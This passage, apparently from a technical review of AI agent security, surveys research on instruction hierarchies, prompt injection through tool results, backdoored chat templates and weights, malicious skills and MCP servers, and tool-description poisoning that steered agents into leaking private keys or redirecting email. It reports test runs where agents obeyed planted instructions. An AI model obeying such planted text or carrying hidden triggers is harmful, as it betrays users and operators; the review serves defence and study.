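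Chen and colleagues divide a task into goals, which state what to accomplish, and constraints, which limit how. They point out that the IH-Challenge training set contains conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals. To fill this gap, they built 9,544 examples in which the system message and the user message each contain an instruction to transform the other's text. For example, the system message might contain an instruction to wrap the user message in tags, while the user message contains one to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response is to wrap the user message in tags without following the instruction in it.

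Chen and colleagues trained two small open models on these examples and tested them on four hierarchy benchmarks. Performance under conflict, as a percentage of performance without it, rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B. In one test, a software project's README file contained an instruction to run an installer. The original Qwen model tried to run it, while the trained version summarised the project and asked first. Chen and colleagues describe what the models learned as treating the higher instruction as a function and the lower one as its argument. That resembles a parameterised query, but the model has only learned a tendency to keep the two separate. Chen and colleagues didn't test attacks adapted to the trained models.

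### Instructions in tool output

Most of the benchmarks that Guo and colleagues describe test conflicts between system or developer messages and user messages. Agents also need the separate skill of resisting instructions in tool results. McCauley and colleagues, at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on both. Their benchmark has 499 tests in which a system message conflicts with a user message and 1,824 in which a tool result contains an instruction the user never gave. Some of the tool tests run in simulators where an agent chooses its own tool calls as it works on code, sells products or handles support tickets.

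Most of the injected requests are harmless in themselves, such as answering in another language or making an extra search, so a model can't rely on recognising dangerous requests and has to consider where each request came from. A request can count as an attack even if it leaves the user's task intact, which closes the loophole in the formula.

On average, the models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of tests but resisted instructions in tool results in only 69.6%. The last two columns below split the tool tests by whether the system message warned the model about tool output.

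| Model | System over user | User over tool | No warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning) | 95.6% | 93.0% | 84.2% | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
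| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

The mean of 69.6% should be interpreted carefully because it gives changes to an answer's format the same weight as unauthorised actions. Models kept to the proper format in only 49.8% of tests, but they resisted instructions to close other people's support tickets in 94.0%. In the tests most relevant to workflow manipulation, models resisted 76.7% of attempts to change a tool call's target or arguments and 63.9% of attempts to suppress a required call.

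When models passed a test by resisting the injected instruction, they usually still completed the user's task rather than refusing to work. In a sample of 10,000 such tests, a grading model judged that 79% of the responses had fully completed the task and another 17% had substantially completed it.

The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 are good evidence that a model can learn not to let orders in tool results take over its work. They aren't a guarantee, because the attacks were fixed in advance and each test had only one user request. The newest models in the study include GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't cover later releases.

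### Rules that appear only in the prompt

An operator can tell the model in the system prompt to distrust tool output, but that instruction is weak evidence that the model will comply. The instruction is itself text with a system tag, and a model that gives that tag too little weight may not follow this instruction either.

The effect of such warnings varies widely. In the tests by McCauley and colleagues, Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite scored almost the same without a warning. A detailed warning raised Grok's score by 58 points and Nova's by less than four. Someone reading only the two system prompts could not have predicted the difference.

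Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, tested a blunter addition on older open models. They gave the models system and user messages with incompatible demands, and added a sentence saying that the model must always follow the system's constraint. On one set of simple tasks, this raised the share of responses that obeyed the system message from 6.6% to 10.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 9.1% to 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4.9% to 31.7% for Llama-3.1-70B. Even with the largest gain, more than two-thirds of responses followed the user's demand or satisfied neither.

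Models could give more weight to claims of status in the text than to the role tag. Zeng and colleagues also put two conflicting demands in the same user message, attributed to people of different rank, such as a chief executive and an intern. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the more senior person in 42.1% of simple cases. It had obeyed the system message less than 11% of the time in the tests without the added sentence. A payment agent with the same weakness might give too much weight to an email whose sender claims to be the finance director.

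A published hierarchy doesn't prove that a model enforces it, either. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Testing the particular model with correctly tagged, conflicting messages, with and without the warning, provides better evidence.

### Changing the model's input

Some researchers try to make the source of each piece of text harder for the model to overlook. One approach, structured queries, reserves special tokens to separate instructions from data and trains the model to respect the boundary. An attacker who learned the delimiters used in spotlighting could type them into an email. Reserved tokens avoid that problem if the harness never produces them when it converts outside text to tokens.

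Segment embeddings go further. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally the word "pay" starts with the same embedding in a clerk's request and in a stranger's email, and the model has to work out from the surrounding tokens which is which. A segment embedding adds a second list of numbers that depends on the rank of the source:

E_f[x_t] = E_tok[x_t] + E_seg[h_t]

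Here x_t is the token at position t, h_t is the rank of the message that contains it, E_tok is the ordinary embedding, E_seg is the segment embedding, and E_f is the sum that enters the model. Every word in the email is now marked with its source. The software still has to assign the correct rank, so this method doesn't help if the application has already lost the label.

Bolliger and Jäger combined both methods in Llama-3.1-8B, using five ranks. They taught the model to recognise the new markers, then trained it to prefer responses that followed the higher-ranking instruction. After the first stage, the model resolved only 33.2% of conflicts correctly, partly because about half of its responses were empty. After the second stage, the best version resolved 83.8% correctly. Most of the improvement therefore came in the second stage, when the model already had the markers and learned which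 instruction should prevail.

They also trained a version without segment embeddings and compared it with an otherwise identical model. The version without them had only a slightly lower average score on conflicts (67.7% versus 71.9%), but it refused 57.6% of harmless requests, compared with 2.4%. Bolliger and Jäger conclude that segment embeddings mainly help a model decide when to refuse. However, the version without them did especially badly when tool data conflicted with instructions from the developer or the user, which matters for agents. When the conflict was with the user, it did worse than the untrained model. The evidence is limited to one small model, with one training run per version and no real tool calls or adaptive attacks.

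Zeng and colleagues change the model's internal calculations without further training. Their method finds the parts of the model where the lower-ranking instruction has more influence on the next word, then strengthens the numbers derived from the higher-ranking text and weakens the others. In the test where an emphatic sentence had raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 4.9% to 31.7%, this method raised it to 92.0%. But the method must first locate the two conflicting passages. For Llama-3.1-8B on more elaborate tasks, a simpler way of locating them reduced the score from 79.2% to 49.0%. In a long email thread, where the hostile sentence could be anywhere, finding it may be harder than adjusting the model's calculations.

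### False information under a correct label

Even a model that enforced roles perfectly would have to use tool results as information, so a false account number on an invoice could still misdirect a payment. A failure to enforce roles can't be the root cause of that error.

The altered currency tool's false bank details would also carry the correct tag, since they did come from the tool. The tag shows which channel the information came through, but not whether someone has tampered with the tool.

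## The view that components are trusted without proof of origin

A model that ranked its instructions perfectly could still do harm if someone had tampered with the files it runs on. An agent's behaviour depends on every component it loads. These include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), any adapter (a small file of extra weights that tunes the model for one kind of work) and the chat template (the program that adds the role tags). They also include all its software packages, MCP servers and skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for particular kinds of job. On the supply-chain view, the decisive mistake comes when an operator installs or updates a component without evidence of who made it and whether anyone has altered it since.

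The public registries that list MCP servers and skills often require little proof of origin. Skills.sh, one of the largest skill catalogues, has no login for publishers, according to *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). It adds a skill to its index when a user downloads the skill with the site's command-line tool. *MCP-38* describes an attacker registering a server under a name that suggests GitHub, on a registry that requires no proof of a connection to GitHub. Kraishan (2026) notes in *Same Name, Different Server* that the code behind such a name runs with the user's credentials and can access the user's files.

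### What each check proves

Suppose the vendor of the payment agent's currency tool releases version 2.1 as a file for customers to download.

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length number that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one byte of the file gives a different hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the downloaded file's hash matches the expected one, the company has the file it expected, but the match doesn't show who made the file. If the company copied the expected hash from the download page, an attacker who controls that page could have replaced both the file and the hash.

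A digital signature ties the file to a signer. The vendor uses a private key to compute the signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, lets publishers sign with an ordinary online identity. *Sentry* (2025) explains that the signer logs in, a certificate connects the signature to that identity, and a public log records both.

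Version pinning means that the company names one version and refuses all others until somebody changes the setting. A pin to "version 2.1" relies on the registry to keep serving the same file under that number, whereas a pin to the file's hash doesn't. Neither kind of pin proves where the file came from. Pinning keeps the company on the version it reviewed, but the company also misses security fixes until someone updates the pin.

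A build attestation is a signed statement of which source code, tools and machine produced a file. If the builder told the truth, it connects the program the company runs to code that its staff can read. A reproducible build removes the need to trust the builder, because anyone can repeat the build and compare the hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, pass this test.

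A bill of materials lists the components inside a product and their versions. It is not evidence of their quality, but if someone later discovers that a component is malicious, the company can use the list to find which of its agents contain it.

In the earlier example, pinning the old file's hash would have blocked the altered currency tool. A signature check would have blocked it only if the attacker who took over the vendor's publishing account had not also gained control of the vendor's signing identity.

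### One model update from publisher to deployment

Suppose also that the payment agent uses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and that the company runs it on its own servers. Several parties handle an update before it reaches those servers.

1. The provider trains the new model and publishes its weights at full precision. It signs the hashes of all the files, and a bill of materials can list the datasets and earlier models it used.
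2. Someone else, often a volunteer, quantises the weights, which means storing each number with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The result is a new file that the provider's signature doesn't cover. An attestation belongs here, naming the source weights, the settings and the software.
3. The volunteer uploads the file to a hub such as Hugging Face, which scans it for malware.
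4. The company downloads the file, checks the signature and attestation, and compares the chat template with the provider's original.
5. The company tests the model on its own invoices, records the file's hash as the approved version, and keeps the previous version.
6. Whenever a server loads the model, it computes the hash again and refuses any file that doesn't match.

Current practice is furthest along at the first step. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification defines a signature over the hashes of the files in a model's folder, and NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that enforcement at download is still manual, so customers mostly have to set up the check themselves.

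The chain usually breaks at the second step. Every round of fine-tuning or quantisation requires new hashes and a new signature (*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, 2025). Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. Of the 198 that contained weights, none recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion and compare the result. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment used in the conversion.

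The gap looks fixable. Liu and Tsai supplied two details that the publishers of four repositories had left out, a compiler setting and the recipe for rounding different parts of the model. They then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality, but it isn't the default. Standards are only starting to cover quantisation. A draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, records hashes of the source weights, the quantised file and the quantising tool. None of the specifications that Liu and Tsai examined requires a record of the calibration data, which influences how the software rounds each weight.

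### Poisoned data, weights and templates

Attackers can plant hidden behaviour during training or in the published files. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers poisoned a model's training data, edited its weights or fine-tuned it so that it behaved normally until a trigger appeared. With one method, the trigger made the model act as if the attacker's text were at the start of its input. The paper also cites *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), in which such behaviour persisted through safety training.

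Inspection doesn't reliably find these backdoors. Nobody can find a rule about account numbers by reading billions of weights, and ordinary tests reveal a trigger only if the testers happen to use it. The scanners on model hubs mainly look for code that runs when a program opens the file, not for backdoors in the weights. Comparing a file with a clean original helps, but not always. Liu and Tsai compared quantised files with honest conversions of the same source. They could detect randomly scattered changes once these affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, but they couldn't detect a targeted edit. If the source weights already contain the backdoor, an honest conversion reproduces it, so the comparison shows no difference.

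The chat template is easier to alter than the weights, but also easier to inspect. It is a short program inside the model file that runs every time the model receives a message. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the templates of existing models without changing the weights. If the user's message contained a certain phrase, the altered template put the attacker's instruction into the system message, ahead of the operator's own rules. Even a model that ranked instructions perfectly by role would obey it, because the instruction is tagged with the highest-ranking role. They found that models which followed instructions more faithfully were easier to exploit, but they don't claim to have shown a causal link.

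Across 18 models, the trigger cut accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. On AgentDojo, the hidden instruction hijacked 61% of tasks with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Delimiters around untrusted data made no measurable difference, because the attacker's text wasn't in that data. Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning. When Fogel and colleagues published, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models locally, had committed to a fix. These were researchers' demonstrations, not recorded attacks.

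A line-by-line comparison with the provider's template would have exposed the added lines. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical at scale, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons and every customisation would raise an alarm. This is less of a problem for a company that runs one model, because an engineer can read the lines that differ. Fogel and colleagues also suggest scanning for the typical structure of a backdoored template. This would have caught their own backdoored template, but an attacker could disguise the structure.

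### Tools that change after approval

Checking a tool's name doesn't reveal whether the tool has changed, as checking a file against a recorded hash would. *ETDI* (2025) describes an attack called a rug pull, in which a provider alters a tool after users have approved it. MCP clients typically attach the approval to the tool's name or to the current session, and don't check the full definition again before each call. In one example, a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number but begins searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them. If the payment agent's currency tool changed in this way, the client wouldn't prompt the clerk to approve it again.

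Harmless changes are so common that a malicious one would hardly stand out. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed a set of MCP servers through successive releases and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Kraishan compared versions of 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry and found that 40.6% had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier, mostly by rewriting a description. 370 servers (4.2%) kept their names but moved their remote address to a different host, which is closer to a rug pull. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client has a way to distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so nobody can look up a tool's earlier description.

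An operator can copy a local tool, record its hash and keep running that copy. But a remote tool runs on the supplier's machine, and the operator receives only its definition and responses. The supplier can replace the program between calls without changing the tool's name, description or version number. A hash of the definition would reveal a change to the description but not to the program.

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks, with the version numbers pinned. Seven tools changed their responses, three of them after a reinstall of the same versions. The changes need not have been malicious, but they show that a version number alone doesn't fix a tool's behaviour. Chen and colleagues propose recording a tool's responses to many test inputs when the operator approves it, then later repeating a secret selection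 of those inputs and comparing the responses. In an experiment with 16 tasks, this reduced the number of tasks corrupted by altered tools from 15 to 9. A company could check a currency tool by asking for the rate on a past date, but a tool that gives the right rate and also sends the company's data elsewhere would pass.

Control of a component can also pass to a stranger, because many registries only link to code on GitHub. When a developer deletes or renames a GitHub account, someone else may be able to claim the old name and publish another program at the address the registry still lists. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found 212 listings of MCP servers that were open to takeover through deleted accounts and 304 through renamed ones. They also found five working GitHub passwords (access tokens) in configuration examples on one registry.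 An attacker could have used these to edit the owners' servers directly.

Skills have the same weakness. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven abandoned repositories, and users had downloaded one of the skills 2,032 times. The researchers reserved the repositories' account names so that attackers couldn't take them. All these figures measure the potential for hijacking rather than actual cases. A skill registry can remove the opportunity by hosting its own copy of each skill, as ClawHub does.

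### What the registry studies found

Studies differ in whether they count components with careless flaws or components built to do harm. Li and Gao applied standard code-analysis rules to MCP servers from four registries and searched tool descriptions for suspicious phrases. Kraishan searched the official registry's MCP servers using simpler text patterns, then checked 294 of the findings by hand.

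For skills, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) describes searching for suspicious files, then running each one in a sandbox to see what it did. *MalSkills* (2026) combines automated analysis with manual review. *After the Party* (2026) compares the verdicts of three scanners on ClawHub. Holzbauer and colleagues took skills that two scanners had flagged and used a language model to judge whether each one fitted the software project around it.

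| Study | Sample | Result | Evidence on false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | MCP servers from four registries, 2025 | 833 vulnerable, 18 with suspicious descriptions | 4 of 41 vulnerable servers checked by hand |
| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers, August 2026 | 11.1% with a high-severity finding | About 7.6% after correction |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 25,187 skills on skills.rest | 21 malicious (0.08%) | 793 of 814 suspects not confirmed |
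| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 skills in seven registries | 400 malicious (0.27%) | 220 of 620 suspects not confirmed |
| *After the Party* | 61,990 skills on ClawHub | Scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) | Most flags meant only "suspicious" |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 flagged pairs of skill and project | 15 still suspicious (0.52%) | Reviewers judged 18 of 18 flagged projects benign |

The MCP figures mostly reflect carelessness. The most common serious problem Kraishan found was a server open to the network without a login. Kraishan used pattern matching to look for hidden instructions in the scanned servers' tool descriptions and found none, though it could have missed better-disguised ones. Most of Li and Gao's 18 suspicious cases were demonstrations. They put the vulnerable share at 1.2% to 4.4% depending on the registry, but they appear to have divided by the number of tools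 rather than servers, so the true share is uncertain.

Raw scanner results are a poor guide to whether a skill is safe. Holzbauer and colleagues report that individual scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of the skills they examined. Five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills and flagged 8,402 between them, but only 33 were flagged by all five. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, shows how such alarms arise. Of 34 critical findings in that library, 28 came from rules that fire when a skill reads a stored setting and contacts the internet, as any skill does when it logs in to its own service with its own key.

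The 0.52% figure could understate how many skills are malicious. It is a share of flagged cases, not of all skills, and an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill. Holzbauer and colleagues also had to leave out ClawHub, where other researchers have confirmed the most malicious skills, because its skills have no GitHub project to compare. The sandbox and manual counts are better evidence that a skill does harm, but they are minimums because any skill that the first scan missed never reached the second stage.

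Scanners can do better than this. *AgentTrap* (2026) reports that a language model reviewing skill files flagged 80 of 91 malicious packages and only 2 of 50 harmless ones. But if 27 in 10,000 skills were malicious, about the rate *MalSkills* confirmed, a reviewer with that accuracy would catch 24 of them and also flag about 400 harmless skills. Cisco's scanner did worse in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), catching 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagging 33 of 60 harmless ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a different configuration of the Cisco scanner flagged only 1.1% of harmless skills but caught only 2.5% of malicious ones.

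### Confirmed malicious skills

*MalSkillBench* (2026) has the largest set of confirmed cases, with 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub and verified by hand. These came from just 50 accounts. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examines 82 skills that each combined a harmless cover story with a hidden purpose. One of them routed the agent's queries through an attacker-controlled proxy (a server that relays traffic). The attacker could then see the stock symbols and portfolio identifiers that users typed in, along with any session tokens, which can give access to a user's account.

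Another 34 of the 82 skills were malicious installers. Their instructions included a setup step that downloaded a program from the attacker and ran it with the user's permissions. The rest mostly searched the user's disk for passwords and keys.

These cases show that attackers do publish harmful skills and that registry scanners let some of them through. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that claim to run security checks. But these cases are weaker evidence about workflow manipulation. Most of the skills in *MalSkillBench* attack through code, and the paper reports finding few that rely on prompt injection. A skill that steals passwords through a script, for example, may leave the agent's work unchanged.

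### A valid signature on a malicious file

The main objection to this diagnosis is that a signature identifies the signer and shows that the file is unchanged, but doesn't show that the file is safe. Whoever ran those 50 ClawHub accounts could have signed every skill they published. Liu and Tsai make the same point about quantised models, where a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored file. An attestation doesn't solve the problem either, because malicious source code can go through an untampered build.

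Honest publishers also sign flawed software. An operator who had verified that mcp-server-git came from Anthropic would still have installed its command injection flaw. Proof of origin would also not restrict access to the servers that Kraishan found open to the network.

Defenders of signing reply that it is meant to support review, not replace it. If an engineer has examined a tool, a hash or signature shows that the company is running the same tool. Signing also makes publishers accountable. Once a registry finds one malicious skill, it can look up everything else the same publisher signed, and the 703 skills from 50 accounts suggest that this would often find more malicious skills. The argument is strongest if the company accepts only a short list of signers it knows. On an open registry, a banned publisher can return under a new name unless the registry makes new identities hard to get.

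Signing also makes revocation possible. A vendor that watches the public signing log can notice a signature it didn't make and announce that the file is bad. Companies then add the file's hash or signer to a list of rejected components. This protects only companies that check the list each time they load a component, and a bill of materials shows them which agents contain it. A company can roll back only if it has kept the last good version and its hash. Truong-Le and colleagues class signing as prevention, rollback as correction and revocation as recovery, so by their classification two of the three benefits come after an attack has begun. Their review also suggests caution about agent safeguards in general, because researchers had directly tested only 278 of the 660 pairings of a safeguard with an attack in the literature.

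Under the counterfactual test, whether a missing check is a root cause depends on the attack. The missing hash pin is a root cause for the altered currency tool, provided the company hadn't yet reviewed and approved the new version. The missing template comparison is a root cause if a backdoored template redirects a payment. But if a skill was malicious from its first release and its author signed it, the missing signature check isn't a root cause, because verifying the signature wouldn't have prevented the attack. If the currency tool is remote, the company has no file to pin and no earlier version to restore. It can only stop calling the tool, which doesn't recover money the agent has already sent.

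## The view that metadata steers agents unmonitored

Metadata is text that describes a tool, file or message, separate from its main content. On this view, agents can be manipulated because they act on metadata that nobody reads, while reviewers inspect code and user prompts. A tool's description can redirect an agent even when the tool has harmless code and comes unaltered from its rightful publisher.

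Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for instructions planted in a tool's description. Its example is a tool whose code only adds two numbers, so a scanner looking for dangerous operations would find none. But the description led Cursor, a coding agent, to read the user's private keys and pass them to the tool. *mcp tool poisoning* (2025) traces the problem to developers who treat descriptions as passive metadata, although descriptions work as prompts in practice.

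### Kinds of metadata

Agents read several kinds of descriptive text that people seldom look at:

- **Tool names and descriptions.** The supplier writes both.
- **Parameter schemas.** Besides types, a schema can contain explanations, default values and lists of options, all in ordinary language.
- **Registry entries.** An agent that searches a registry for a tool reads the publishers' summaries.
- **Other agents' self-descriptions.** An agent that delegates work may choose a partner by its stated skills.
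- **File names.** Listing a folder adds the name of every file to the context, including files the agent never opens.
- **Document properties.** A PDF invoice has fields for a title, an author and keywords.
- **Hidden page text.** Web pages contain comments and image descriptions that a browser doesn't normally display.

Most of the controlled evidence concerns tool metadata. Attacks on tools and their interfaces are also the largest group in the review by Truong-Le and colleagues.

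### From the server to the model

The description of the payment agent's currency tool reaches the model in five steps.

1. At the start of a session, the harness connects to the vendor's server and requests a list of its tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, description and parameter schema. MCP sets no limit on the length or content of a description.
3. The harness may show the clerk some of this text and ask for approval.
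4. The harness copies the text into the prompt, along with the definitions of all the other tools.
5. The harness sends the text to the model again at every later step, whether or not the agent has called the tool.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) examined eleven agent frameworks and OpenAI's plain API in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. None of them checked a tool description before passing it to the model.

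The model chooses each step from its whole context, so a tool's description can affect requests that never call the tool. The false line about a clearing account in the currency tool's description had this effect.

Invariant Labs demonstrated this by connecting Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server that offered a tool for adding numbers. That tool's description contained a false rule about email. When a user asked Cursor to send a message, Cursor used the trusted email tool but sent the message to the attacker instead of the recipient the user had named.

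### What an approval screen shows

In that demonstration, only the arguments of the email call revealed the wrong recipient. Cursor asked for confirmation before running a tool, but in the test with the private keys its dialog hid the full arguments, even in the extended view. Cursor may have changed since 2025, but the problem extends beyond Cursor. The "conventional" design in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of approval screens, omits a call's arguments, the relevant policy and the agent's earlier actions.

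The text a user approves can also differ from the text the model receives. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, notes that MCP doesn't require the two to match. He tested eight ways of planting text in tool metadata and error messages, and all eight reached the model. Software that displayed the metadata in full would expose all but one of them to users who read it. But displaying the original description doesn't protect users if the server changes it after they approve it.

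Many users don't read carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and file systems and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

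Software makers nevertheless rely on this review. Shaikh and Montaruli reported the lack of checks to four organisations, and all four rejected the reports. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that host applications protect against changed descriptions by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, a framework maker, replied that its library "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation".

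Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, replied that operators are supposed to connect only to servers they trust. On this view, tool poisoning is a problem of where tools come from. The reply is partly right, since an operator who rejected the malicious server would never have loaded its description. But companies usually trust a supplier only for a particular purpose. A company may trust a vendor to report exchange rates without wanting the vendor's text to influence where its payments go.

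### Metadata that biases the choice of tool

A tool's description can attract an agent without containing any instruction. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested this with two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. In each trial, the model received one request and two tools, and had to call exactly one of the tools. The two descriptions shared the same core, but one added four kinds of praise that were meant to contain no checkable facts: superlatives, popularity, endorsements and promises of happy users. Neutral filler kept the descriptions at similar lengths, and every trial ran with the tools in both orders.

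Praise raised the rate at which GPT-5.4-nano chose the tool from 53% to 96% of trials, and GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 47% to 90%. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, increased selection about as much as a single superlative.

If both tools can do the job, the user may lose nothing. The bias is more serious when the praised tool is inadequate. In tests where the tool's numeric limit was too small for the task (in one task, 5 MB for a 300 MB file), praise increased how often GPT-5.4-nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 0% to 21%. But praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language.

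Wang's main tests used only two tools and two small models. Independent raters have yet to check whether the praise contains factual claims, so the results are provisional. In an exploratory test with five tools, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini chose the heavily advertised one every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 47% of trials, against 20% expected by chance. The sales text was also longer and implied better capabilities, so praise alone may not explain the result.

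*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) had already reported that some edits to a tool's description increased its use up to tenfold in GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that models can also favour one of several equivalent tools when nobody is trying to influence them, so a strong preference for one supplier does not prove manipulation.

### Metadata that changes how other tools are used

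Shaikh and Montaruli carried out the largest recent test of tool poisoning in July 2026. They connected 18 models to a malicious server and to one with five genuine tools for handling files and web requests. They ran 45 attacks on each model through all twelve set-ups (the eleven frameworks and OpenAI's API). The usual aim was to make the agent send a planted secret to an address the researchers controlled.

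The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid tests overall and in 27.2% of those in the largest group, which relied on poisoned descriptions. Success rates by model ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 1.5% and GPT-5.5 at 12.4%. Nine of the twelve set-ups had overall rates between 23% and 26%, so the choice of model usually mattered much more than the choice of framework.

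The headline rate only loosely measures influence over other tools. In about half of the successes, the model called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call but sent nothing. A genuine web tool contacted the attacker's address in 742 tests, about 8% of valid tests, and the secret reached that address in 255 of them.

Shaikh and Montaruli didn't run the same tasks with clean descriptions, which makes it harder to judge whether an attack stopped the agent from finishing its work. The missing comparison matters little for the 742 web requests, because an agent with no poisoned text would have had no reason to contact the attacker's address.

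Ahmed and Abbas (2026) made that comparison in a smaller experiment, *Labels Are Not Endpoints*. They gave four small open models the same tasks with clean and poisoned metadata, and with one, three or five tools. Their grading program could record a success only if the metadata was poisoned, so it labelled identical behaviour differently, and attacks at first seemed to succeed only with poisoned metadata. Regrading showed that 58 supposed attacks were authorised work. Only three transfers of protected data and one unauthorised forwarding remained among 180 distinct requests. Ahmed and Abbas decline to treat this as a general attack rate, but their error shows how a missing or badly graded baseline can create an apparent effect.

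In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) have the clearest design for testing the narrower question of whether one tool's description can change the use of another. They added poisoned tools to the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers, which had 353 genuine tools in all. An attack counted as successful only if the model requested a genuine tool to carry it out. Some attacks altered the control flow by adding a call the user hadn't asked for, and others altered the data flow by changing an argument of the requested call, such as an email's recipient. The success rate averaged 36.5% over 20 model settings and was highest for o1-mini, at 72.8%.

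These models are now old, and the more capable ones were often more vulnerable. The 2026 results are mixed on this point. The newest Claude models did much better than their predecessors, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2 (43.7% versus 21.6%). Shaikh and Montaruli caution that their attacks follow published techniques, so a low rate may partly reflect training on similar examples.

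### What monitoring would need

To investigate a misdirected payment, the company needs a record of the exact context at each step, including the tool definitions as the model received them and the full arguments of every call. An ordinary chat log contains neither. Ahmed and Abbas found their grading error because they had kept such a record. They also found from it that their 10,200 runs contained only 180 distinct requests, and that the defences they had planned to test had never changed the prompts. Such a record is sensitive because it contains whatever private data the agent read.

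The company also needs to compare descriptions between versions. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend storing a hash of each description and schema when a tool first appears, then raising an alarm or blocking the tool if either changes. None of the frameworks they tested does this. The hash has to cover all the text the model sees. Padilla's scanner requests the tool list twice and compares names and schema hashes, so it could miss a change confined to the description. Someone would also have to read the many harmless edits, and comparing versions doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start.

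Finally, the record should link each action to the text that preceded it, though this link doesn't establish what caused the action. The invoice, the clerk's request, the agent's notes and every tool description in the context all precede the payment call. If the false account number appears in both the currency tool's description and an email, a reader can't tell from the log which one the model used.

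A claim of cause needs a comparison with what the agent would have done without the text. *CausalArmor* (2026) defines the influence of a piece of context X on an action Y as:

Δ_X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Here C is the whole context and P is the probability that the model chooses the action. If removing a sentence from an email cuts the probability of a payment from 80% to 8%, the difference is log 10 (about 2.3 with natural logarithms), meaning the sentence made the payment ten times as likely. *AttriGuard* makes a related comparison by rerunning the agent with the influence of outside text weakened to see whether the agent still makes the call.

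Both methods were designed mainly for text that agents read while working, and they are harder to apply to tool descriptions. An agent can't call a tool it can't see, so removing the chosen tool's description will always appear to have a large effect. A fairer test would replace the description with a neutral one. Duplicate text is also a problem, as in the counterfactual test, because removing one copy changes little.

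*MindGuard* (2025) looks inside the model instead. In one example, it traced a request to read a private key back to the poisoned description of a different tool. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that this requires access to the model's internals, which customers who use a model through an API don't have.

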